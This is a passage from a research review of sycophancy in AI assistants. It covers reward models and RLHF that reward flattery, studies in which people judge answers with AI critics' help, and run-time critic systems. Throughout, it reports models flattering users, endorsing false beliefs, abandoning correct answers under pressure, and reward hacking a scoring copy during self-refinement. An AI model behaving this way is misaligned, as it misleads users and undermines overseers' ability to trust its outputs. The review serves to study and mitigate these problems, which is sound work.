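Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that much of this preference is for agreement with valid claims. They measured how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. For valid factual claims, this gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But the largest gap they highlight, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, such as a user insisting he was right to read his partner's messages. For the same kind of claim, the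 gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Their reassuring summary therefore fits factual questions better than personal ones, at least when ordinary users do the voting.

The researchers suspect that the annotators' role matters. A Chatbot Arena voter may simply pick the answer they like, while someone working on a project about diverse values may think harder about which answer is better. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the annotators.

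### How people rate advice about themselves

The lunch plan is personal to the founder, so she might rate the answer more generously than a stranger would. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such ratings in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with an assistant that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour.

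Participants who received approval rated the answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the assistant more, and their ratings of how likely they were to use it again were 13% higher. But they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, participants who imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single reply also rated approving replies higher. Across all three experiments, the increase in rated quality was about 9% to 15%.

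These results show that people prefer approval to disapproval, which isn't quite the same as preferring flattery to honesty. According to the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the disapproving assistant in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". This is like comparing the flattering answer in the lunch-plan example with the blunt one that tells the founder not to run a business. Nobody in these experiments rated anything like the tactful answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

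### What the reward model learned

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, had picked up this preference. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against two truthful answers, one that only disagreed and one that explained the mistake.

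In 95% of cases, the reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a truthful answer that disagreed without giving reasons. The sycophantic answer did give reasons, so the result may reflect a preference for explanations as much as for flattery. When the truthful answer also gave reasons, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest group of misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

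Crowd-workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose the wrong answer, it was probably because they believed it, not because it flattered them. Fixing this might require raters with access to the facts rather than more raters of the same kind.

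The researchers deliberately made the test severe. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and used a similar reward model to pick the most appealing one, but they didn't select the corrections this way. An ordinary flattering answer would be less persuasive than the ones they picked.

They also compared a learned standard with a stated one in the same reward model. It scored conversations either as usual or with a short exchange added at the start, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. They used each version to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an assistant trained only to be helpful. The version with the added exchange consistently picked less sycophantic answers, although its weights were the same.

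Even with the ordinary version, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem as it chose from more answers. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant increasingly repeated users' mistakes and adjusted its feedback to what they liked.

In a harder test, an assistant instructed to be sycophantic wrote the answers, and each critic chose from 4,096 of them. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model chose sycophantic answers about 75% of the time. An ideal critic, which always chose a truthful answer when there was one, would have done so about 25% of the time. The request for truth narrowed this gap somewhat, but most of it remained.

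One likely reason is that the hardest misconceptions were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and its reward model may well have made some of the same errors. Instructing a critic to prefer true answers does little good if it has the facts wrong. A rule against calling negative margins strong would fail in the same way if the critic misread the courier's price.

### How a slight preference can grow

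A preference of 55% to 45% may look harmless, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They begin with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn choices into scores:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, its score must be ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than the other answer's. Ideal training then multiplies the probability of every possible answer by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly the developer optimises for the score, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

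Suppose the assistant flatters the founder in 20% of its answers, and every flattering answer scores 0.20 higher than every honest one. Training raises the share of flattering answers to 23% when β is 1, 41% when β is 5 and 65% when β is 10, although the raters' preference is the same in each case. If the assistant never flattered her before training, the share would stay at zero, because training multiplies the share it starts with.

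A developer can't rule out this problem by comparing average scores. For example, if every honest answer scores 1, while nine out of ten flattering answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5, the flattering answers average only 0.5. With β at 0.1, flattery falls slightly, from 20% to 19.4%. With β at 1, it rises to 59%, because the few answers that score 5 become much more common. A critic that catches most flattery but badly overrates one type of it could therefore make an assistant worse.

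Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often scored agreeing with a false belief higher than correcting it, and that these gaps in score changed behaviour in every set-up they tried. The theory also fits OpenAI's explanation that its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

### Assistants that flatter before preference training

Most of the researchers in Ye and colleagues' survey blamed preference learning for sycophancy, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They studied three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference training follows. The table gives average sycophancy scores across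 the three models. The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's opinion, and flattered or indulged users who asked for personal advice.

| Test | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
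| Flattery in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, and the average increase in those four was 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was 0.3 points. The large increase in the last row happened before preference training. However, OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests during preference training, so the effect may depend on a developer's data and methods.

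The researchers also scored the training data by how strongly it activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. Examples used for instruction tuning and for preference training had similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence against blaming preferences. It is weaker evidence than the test scores, because preference training depends more on the difference between chosen and rejected answers than on their average content. The chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three model families.

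Human preferences could also have had an influence earlier, during instruction tuning, because frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the examples. The researchers can't trace this influence because the companies behind those models don't publish their training data.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the debate has mixed up two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 saved versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every later version gave way more often than its base model, including versions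 with only instruction tuning.

This seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where base models abandoned correct answers most often. But the tests differ, because Yang and colleagues' simulated users also argued their case and cited sources. A model may resist an objection without evidence but give way to an invented citation. The question also remains open because Yao and colleagues cite a study by Blank and colleagues in which models' tendency to give way grew mainly during preference training.

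The two studies that re-examine the usual explanation also measure different things. Yang and colleagues' opinion test counts any agreement with the user's political or philosophical views as sycophantic, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a fault only where the user needed correcting. To reduce sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative annotators and a better balance of examples in preference data, but Yang and colleagues think developers have to start with the data for pre-training and instruction tuning.

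For critics, the origin of flattery matters less than whether the reward model penalises it. Sharma and colleagues noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and argued that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it. The same criticism applies to the average change of 0.3 points, because preference training did little to reduce the flattery, even though it may not have caused it.

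### Better labels and biased rules

All this evidence counts against labels that record which answer people liked, but not against direct training itself, because a developer can train the same kind of model on other labels. Two options that don't depend on anyone's taste are stance-reversal labels and pairs in which a writer has planted a known fault in an honest answer. Experts who have read the courier's quote could also label answers to the founder, although they would need to agree on what counts as sycophancy.

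A critic that applies written rules can also favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

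They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that applied one rubric at a time. For each of 20 values, one rubric favoured the value and another its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end.

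This effect is modest, even though the researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Another 20 values picked at random produced differences in both directions. A judge with neutral instructions led to a rate of 37.9%, only 2 points below that of the models trained to show the values. In a separate experiment on 14 models, placing a description of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without any training.

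A developer can delete the offending line from the social-harmony rubric, but it's harder to correct a bias in the model that applies the rubric. If base models defer more to a professor than to an unreliable source, a critic built on such a model might judge the flattering answer less strictly when the founder says she has run restaurants for 20 years. The developer could check by giving the critic the same plan and answer with and without that sentence. Her experience doesn't change the courier's price, so the verdict on the margins should stay the same.

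## Trials in which people judge answers with a critic's help

People who judge answers without help can miss flattery or even prefer it. A critic's comment can help them in a way a score can't, because it points out a specific flaw, such as a courier missing from a plan. They then only have to confirm the flaw instead of searching the whole plan for it.

This is the reasoning behind *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI study. But a comment helps only if the critic can show the person the flaw. A missing cost is easy to show. It's harder to show that the assistant held the founder to a lower standard than a lender would, because the grader would need to see how the assistant treats other plans. Sometimes a comment makes checking no easier. Saunders and colleagues give the example of advice on solving climate change, where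 checking the answer raises hard economic questions, and checking those leads back to predictions about the climate.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to imitate critiques that people had written. They then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of one aspect of a long passage, such as the setting of a story. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could copy any of them into their lists.

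Labellers who had a critic's help found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summary, the share of summaries in which they found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied, so they may have accepted some without much thought.

To check this, the researchers used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the critic's help. The writers also judged whether the other criticisms of their summaries were fair. They accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

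These results are encouraging for catching sycophancy, because most of the model's critiques pointed out something the summary had left out, and the answer about the lunch plan has the same problem. But even with help, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking at most about ten minutes, and the researchers warn that the benefit may not carry over to harder ones.

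### Flaws that a model can't explain

A model may rate an answer as poor but be unable to generate a criticism that explains why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and picked the better one by two methods. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw, and the second used people's ratings of how serious the model's written criticisms were.

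Choosing answers by the estimates gave better results than choosing by the criticisms for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse results for addition and a reading test. On summaries, the gap was about as large for big models as for small ones, so using bigger models may not close it.

The gap might consist of real flaws that the model cannot describe, but the estimates may also rely on clues that aren't flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and predict that this person's summaries tend to be worse. A classifier for flattery could similarly rely on exclamation marks. A developer could still use its scores to decide which answers people should read closely, but the scores would not give those people anything specific to check.

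### When the judge already believes the answer

A grader usually reads an answer before reading criticism of it, and may already believe the answer by then. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated which was right, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

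The list made no significant difference. Participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it answered 74%. A separate group of ten people who had no AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers didn't help, but even after 20 minutes of checking, the main study's participants were no more accurate than the AI.

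Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and still more confident after their research, even when the answer was wrong. In the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), several participants explain that they looked for evidence against the answer, found none and concluded that it must be right. The suggested research points were part of the problem. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

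A grader could make the same mistake with the lunch plan. After reading that the margins are strong, the grader might check the price, ingredients and packaging in the profit table and find that every figure fits that claim, because the table leaves out the courier. The effect could be stronger for the founder, who badly wants her plan to work, than for the participants, who had no reason to want a particular answer about contract law to be true.

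Still, the study doesn't show that critics fail, because nobody told the participants that an answer was wrong or pointed to the evidence against it. An earlier experiment in the same project came closer to giving that kind of help. Its 192 participants each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but people who read them did better on questions where the model's answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. For the lunch plan, it suggests showing the grader a case that the business will lose money as well as the case that it will succeed.

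Recchia and colleagues also question the success reported in a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could consult a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, though, participants who talked to the model longer were right less often. Participants may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't, which raises the score without catching the model's mistakes.

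### Showing evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has tested which parts of an AI's assessment people should see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's assistant. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

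The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with people reviewing only 15% of the sentences.

The researchers then tried nine forms of help. On the 280 difficult sentences, individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people scored 79.3% with this help and 71.3% without it. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the help and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no measurable harm.

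Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were alone when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, and average accuracy can hide it. Bridgers, one of the researchers, explained in a talk before the results were available (*Scalable Oversight*, 2024) that help can raise overall accuracy while making people less accurate whenever the AI is mistaken. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

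For the lunch plan, this suggests putting the courier's quote beside the profit table and letting the grader do the sum. The grader might then notice if the critic has misread the quote. This would be harder with praise of the founder's instincts, because the only evidence may be the praise itself.

When the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with those of people who had seen the evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%, 2 points higher than with people who had no help. But many of the assisted people may have had more practice. In a later round, the same combination reached 90.3% with people who had no help but had become better at the task. By then, the evidence no longer significantly changed people's accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. Much of the apparent benefit of the evidence may have come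 from practice.

Sending uncertain cases to people works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people do better on the cases they receive. Neither condition is certain to hold for flattery. In the tests by Petrov and colleagues, some models were more confident when they gave sycophantic proofs. If graders like flattery, they could do worse than the critic on the uncertain cases. A developer should test both conditions on labelled answers before deciding which cases people will judge.

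Some questions about flattery, such as how much comfort to offer after a death, have no answer key. In a post about their research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people must stay involved in such judgments because people are the source of information about human values. A reader replied that people contradict themselves and answer differently in different contexts. The researchers agreed that quick preferences can be unreliable and suggested discussion among people with different backgrounds. Such discussion would be better suited to writing a rule about comfort than to reviewing thousands of answers.

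### Criticising the criticism

When an answer is too hard to judge, critiques of it might be easier to judge. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 exam questions. Some people answered a question. Others read two of these answers and wrote a critique with their own verdict. Others read two answers and two of these critiques before deciding.

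People at the later stages had more work to draw on, so higher accuracy could just reflect the extra effort. To allow for this, the researchers also took majority votes among answers or critiques that required about the same total effort as one critique of critiques. These are the results for school mathematics:

| What each person did | Accuracy of one person | Accuracy with equal total effort |
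|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 66.3% | 81.8% |
| Judged two answers | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| Judged two critiques | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Most of the 24-point rise in the middle column disappears when the methods are compared at equal effort. Across the five sets of questions, judging critiques was 0 to 4 points more accurate than a vote among ordinary critiques. With 64 questions, a 4-point difference is fewer than three questions.

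The researchers also tested people on harder questions that an AI answered better than they did. On difficult mathematics, people alone scored 43.8% and the larger of two AI models scored 63.3%. People who judged the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70.3%. Adding another round of critiques reduced the score to 65.6%.

For the lunch plan, a grader might read one critic's comment that the courier makes every meal unprofitable and another's that the margins are sound. The grader would then know to check the margins. But if both critics had missed the courier, their agreement would only make the grader more confident in the flattering answer.

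### How users notice flattery without a critic

Users have found their own ways to check for flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people noticed exaggerated praise at the start of an answer. Others compared answers from several assistants, asked the same question in different ways or tested the assistant on something they already knew. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas and reported that it supported them all.

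Many users tried to prevent flattery by asking neutral questions or telling the assistant to challenge them. Some had learned to skip the compliments, which saves time, but a founder who skips the praise for her instincts still won't learn about the courier if the answer doesn't mention it.

Other users welcomed the affirmation, especially during trauma, isolation or mental illness. By keyword count, about 10% of the discussion was positive and 9% negative, although such counts can't reliably identify what people meant. A warning beside every comforting reply would probably annoy some of the people who most value such replies. The timing of a warning may matter too. One person lost all motivation for a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from flattery. These reports come from people who had noticed or heard about the problem, so they can't show how often users miss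 it or whether the remedies these people described work.

### A cited rule or a learned comment

A rule-based critic could write, "This answer breaks the rule that an assessment must state any error that would change the user's decision." A critic trained on examples could write, "The profit table omits delivery, which the appendix lists at $5 a meal." The second comment gives the grader more to check because it shows where the error is. The first explains why the omission matters, but the grader still has to find it.

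A rule is more useful when people disagree about whether something, such as praise for the founder's instincts, is a fault, because the grader can see the standard and dispute it. But a cited rule could also make a mistaken verdict look official and lead graders to rely on the critic too much. OpenAI also warns that its policy-reading critics sometimes invent rules.

The two kinds of critic can also write the same comment. A rule-based critic can quote the appendix if its instructions require evidence, and a critic trained on examples can learn to cite rules. The most useful comment would probably give the evidence, then the rule, and leave the verdict to the grader.

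None of these trials tests sycophancy or manipulation directly, or compares cited rules with learned comments. A suitable trial would include answers with known faults and honest answers written in equally warm language. Some people would judge the answers without help, while others would be shown a score, a learned comment, a comment that cites a rule, or only the relevant passages. To test manipulation, the trial could include pairs of answers that urge the same decision, one by fair means and the other by unfair means.

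The researchers would need to separate the form of a comment from its accuracy. If the critic trained on examples found more faults, people using it might do better even if its comments were harder to check. One part of the trial should therefore use the real critics, and another should present the same findings, including the same mistakes, in the form each critic uses. The researchers should report people's results separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong.

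Some participants should also judge advice about their own lives. In the live conversations studied by Cheng and colleagues, people who received approving answers rated their own behaviour 1.04 points higher for being right than people who received disapproving ones, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the conflict. A trial could measure how much a critic's comment beside the approving answer reduces these differences.

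A trial would need about 2,000 independent judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like DeepMind's, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It would need more in practice, because judgments by the same person aren't independent. The researchers should also repeat the trial with the same people some weeks later, because DeepMind's most useful form of help stopped making a difference once people had practised.

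## Experiments in which a critic corrects answers at run time

A critic can also step in before the user sees an answer. The answering model writes a draft, and the critic either passes it or vetoes it with a comment. After a veto, the model revises the draft and the critic checks it again, until a draft passes or the system reaches a limit on rounds. Constitutional AI used a similar critique step to produce training data, but here the revised answer goes to the user. The founder would see only the second draft, which corrects the first one's praise for her margins.

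Neither model's weights change, so the answering model can't learn from one conversation how to get higher scores from the critic in the next. Within a conversation, though, its answers can still drift towards whatever the critic scores highly. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays for five rounds while a second copy scored each version and suggested changes. The second copy's scores rose and stayed high, but human graders using the same rubric gave the last versions lower marks. A third copy, which saw only one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human graders'. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and both models are old, but a developer could easily guard against it by hiding the earlier drafts from the critic.

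### The Silicon Mirror

Shah (2026), in *The Silicon Mirror*, tested a run-time critic on sycophancy. The system first estimates how hard the user is pushing for agreement. It searches the user's messages for telltale phrases and rates three traits from 0 to 1: how much the user expects agreement (*α*), how sceptical the user is (*σ*) and how firmly the user holds a mistaken belief (*γ*). It then calculates

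risk = (0.3*α* + 0.2(1 − *σ*) + 0.3*γ*) × *M* + *B*,

with a maximum of 1. *M* depends on whether the user tries a tactic such as pleading or citing fake research, and *B* adds up to 0.15 in long conversations. When the risk exceeds 0.7, the system tells the answering model to put accuracy before agreeableness and turns on "friction mode".

The rule-based critic checks whether the draft has the required tone and whether it endorses a false premise. It can veto drafts only in friction mode, and after two vetoes the system sends the third draft without checking it.

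That restriction could leave the founder unprotected. Suppose the system rates her 0.9 for expecting agreement, 0.2 for scepticism and 0.8 for confidence in her mistake. She uses no tactics, so we can take *M* as 1 and *B* as 0. Her risk is then 0.27 + 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.67, and the critic can't veto the flattering draft.

Shah used 437 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. In each conversation, a simulated user asserted a misconception and increased the pressure over three turns. The table shows how often the final answer was sycophantic, with 95% confidence intervals.

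| Answering model | No intervention | Told to be truthful | Silicon Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.6% (7.0 to 12.8) | 2.1% (0.9 to 3.9) | 1.4% (0.5 to 3.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% (41.2 to 50.8) | 8.5% (6.0 to 11.5) | 14.2% (11.1 to 17.8) |

The Silicon Mirror greatly reduced sycophancy in both models, but a plain instruction to be truthful did almost as well on Claude and better on Gemini. Claude gave nine sycophantic answers with the plain instruction and six with the Silicon Mirror, a difference that could easily be chance. Shah argues that the extra complexity is still worthwhile where a single sycophantic answer could do harm.

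The critic may have contributed little. Friction mode never turned on for Gemini, probably because Shah had developed the list of phrases on conversations with Claude. The critic therefore vetoed nothing, and Gemini's whole drop from 46.0% to 14.2% came from the system's default instructions. In a separate test of the risk score on 100 TruthfulQA scenarios, friction mode turned on in only 7%, so the critic may not have vetoed many of Claude's drafts either.

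### A judge from the same model

The main judge was Claude, the same model that had written the answers, run in a separate context with a strict definition of sycophancy. If Claude has learned a misconception, it might endorse it in an answer and then approve that answer as the judge. As a check, Shah had Gemini judge 150 of Claude's answers, and the two judges agreed on 149.

The 99.3% agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Claude's judge called only 57 of Claude's 1,311 answers sycophantic, about 4%. If the 150 checked answers were typical, only six or seven were sycophantic, and a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed about 96% of the time. Shah reports no such check on Gemini's answers, where sycophancy was much more common, and no human judges took part.

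The judge's definition of sycophancy may also favour the system. The judge counts an answer as sycophantic if it opens with strong affirmation that softens the correction, and in friction mode the system instructs the model to start with the evidence. Some of the improvement on Claude could therefore come from putting the correction first, though this would still help founders who might otherwise stop reading after the praise.

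A bigger gap is that every simulated user in the test was wrong, so the test can't measure how often the system would make an assistant contradict a user who was right.

### Counting repaired and spoiled answers

A critic can make a good answer worse if the answering model accepts a mistaken comment. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the critic's comments might lead it to correct 10 of the 20 wrong answers but spoil 6 of the 80 right ones.

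| | Right after the critique | Wrong after the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (80) | 74 | 6 |
| Wrong at first (20) | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **84** | **16** |

The critic fixed half of the assistant's mistakes but gave six users worse answers, for a net gain of four answers. A developer who reported only the fixes would leave out those six users.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers repaired and *k* the share of right answers spoiled, then

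change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

This is positive when *a* is less than *c* / (*c* + *k*). In the example, *c* is 50% and *k* is 7.5%, so the critic helps an assistant whose initial accuracy is below 87% and harms one whose accuracy is above it. At the same rates, an assistant that started with 90 right answers out of 100 would have 5 wrong answers corrected and almost 7 right ones spoiled.

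Sycophancy critics will often work close to this limit. If 9% of answers are sycophantic, as Anthropic found in requests for personal guidance, a critic that repairs half of them increases the number of good answers only if it spoils fewer than about 5% of the sound ones. This calculation treats all answers as equally important, though, and saving the founder's livelihood may justify making several recipes slightly worse.

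The shares of wrong answers repaired and right answers spoiled both depend on the answering model as well as the critic. For instance, if a critic caught 80% of wrong answers and the model fixed five out of eight of those, together they would repair 50% of wrong answers. If the critic also objected to 10% of right answers and the model changed three out of four of those to wrong ones, they would spoil 7.5% of right answers. A developer can reduce this damage by making the critic more accurate or the model better at rejecting bad advice.

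### How easily models give way

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested how accuracy changes when a system repeatedly asks a model to reconsider, as many AI agents do. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. Their average accuracy started at 60.4% and fell by 1.8 percentage points when a simulated user asked "Are you sure?", by 3.5 when the models listed reasons for and against their own answers, and by 6.3 when the user contradicted them.

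After a contradiction, the models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 19.4% of cases and a wrong answer to a right one in 6.1%. But those changes imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, twice the reported fall, and Jittham doesn't explain the difference. The finding that accuracy fell is more credible than the exact size of the fall.

The study's setup also differs from correction by a critic in ways that could make the damage look worse. The user always took the opposite view and gave no evidence, whereas a useful critic would object selectively and cite evidence such as the courier's quote. The reviews also gave the models little to check, and the prompt asked for a one-word answer.

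Lee found that a model can gain more accuracy from being challenged when it has more room to reason. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and a simulated user then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When one of them, Qwen3-4B, could write at most 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) before its final answer, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy changed by −1.3 points (95% interval −3.3 to 0.6). With up to 1,024 tokens, those rates rose to 43.2% and 13.6%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points (95% interval 2.9 to 8.5). A run-time system should therefore let the answering model reason about a comment before revising its answer, even though the user has to wait longer.

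Just making a model change its answers less often is not a good solution. Lee also altered Qwen3-4B's internal activations to stop it from abandoning right answers. In one test that gave the model no room to reason, this cut spoiled answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut repairs from 13.8% to 1.5%.

### Training a model to handle criticism

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained models to repair more answers without spoiling as many. Methods such as CTRL reward the critic when a revision improves, but ReCrit trains the answering model. The model answers a science question, receives a stock comment that opposes, questions or supports its answer, and then answers again. Its reward depends on both answers:

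| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for the first two rows and the same for the last two. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the model to try again. When the researchers raised it to 0.4, the model corrected fewer wrong answers and spoiled more right ones.

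The next table gives average results on chemistry, biology and earth science questions for a model with 9 billion parameters. The middle columns are shares of all questions, not of the answers that started out wrong or right.

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
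| Reward for the change, after tuning | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| The same, plus a finalising model | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

The tuned reward improved both rates. The finalising model reads the question and the candidate answers, then reasons briefly before choosing. It raised accuracy further but also changed more right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did.

These gains depend partly on how often the model was wrong initially. The full system started with 46.6% of its answers right, corrected about 25% of the wrong ones and made about 10% of the right ones wrong. If 80 out of 100 answers were right at the start, the system would correct 5 and make 8 wrong at the same rates. Without the finalising model, it would correct about 3 and make about 3 wrong. The rates would probably change on easier questions, but a developer with an accurate assistant shouldn't expect gains as large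 as Xu and colleagues report.

The stock comments also contain no information about the question. The model learns from them to recheck its work, which might lead it to notice the missing courier, but it does not learn to judge whether a critic has read the courier's quote correctly.

### Checking an answer against its own reasoning

A critic might spoil fewer answers if it objected only when an answer contradicted the model's own reasoning. In an example from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026), GPT-5.1 correctly counts 15 integers, notes that the user's suggestion of 7 is wrong, and then answers 7. A critic could catch this without being given the right answer. It could also catch a draft that praises the founder's margins after the model has calculated a loss, but it would miss the problem if the model never read the appendix.

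Chang reports that a judge with up to five retries cut GPT-5.1's sycophancy on school mathematics from 11.4% to zero, while the system still accepted 88% of correct suggestions from users. Chang claims that the judge works without the correct answer, but the published prompt includes that answer for the judge to compare with the model's, so the experiment doesn't test the proposed method.

### How many rounds to allow

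Each additional round of correction brings a smaller gain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that the rates at which a model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones stay constant across rounds. In the worked count, accuracy would then rise from 80% to 84%, 85.7% and 86.4% over three rounds. It would approach but never pass 87%, the break-even point at which each round spoils as many answers as it repairs. The theory closely matched five-round tests in which models corrected themselves, though a separate critic might behave differently. If the theory also holds for critics, a limit of two rewrites, like the Silicon Mirror's, loses little accuracy.

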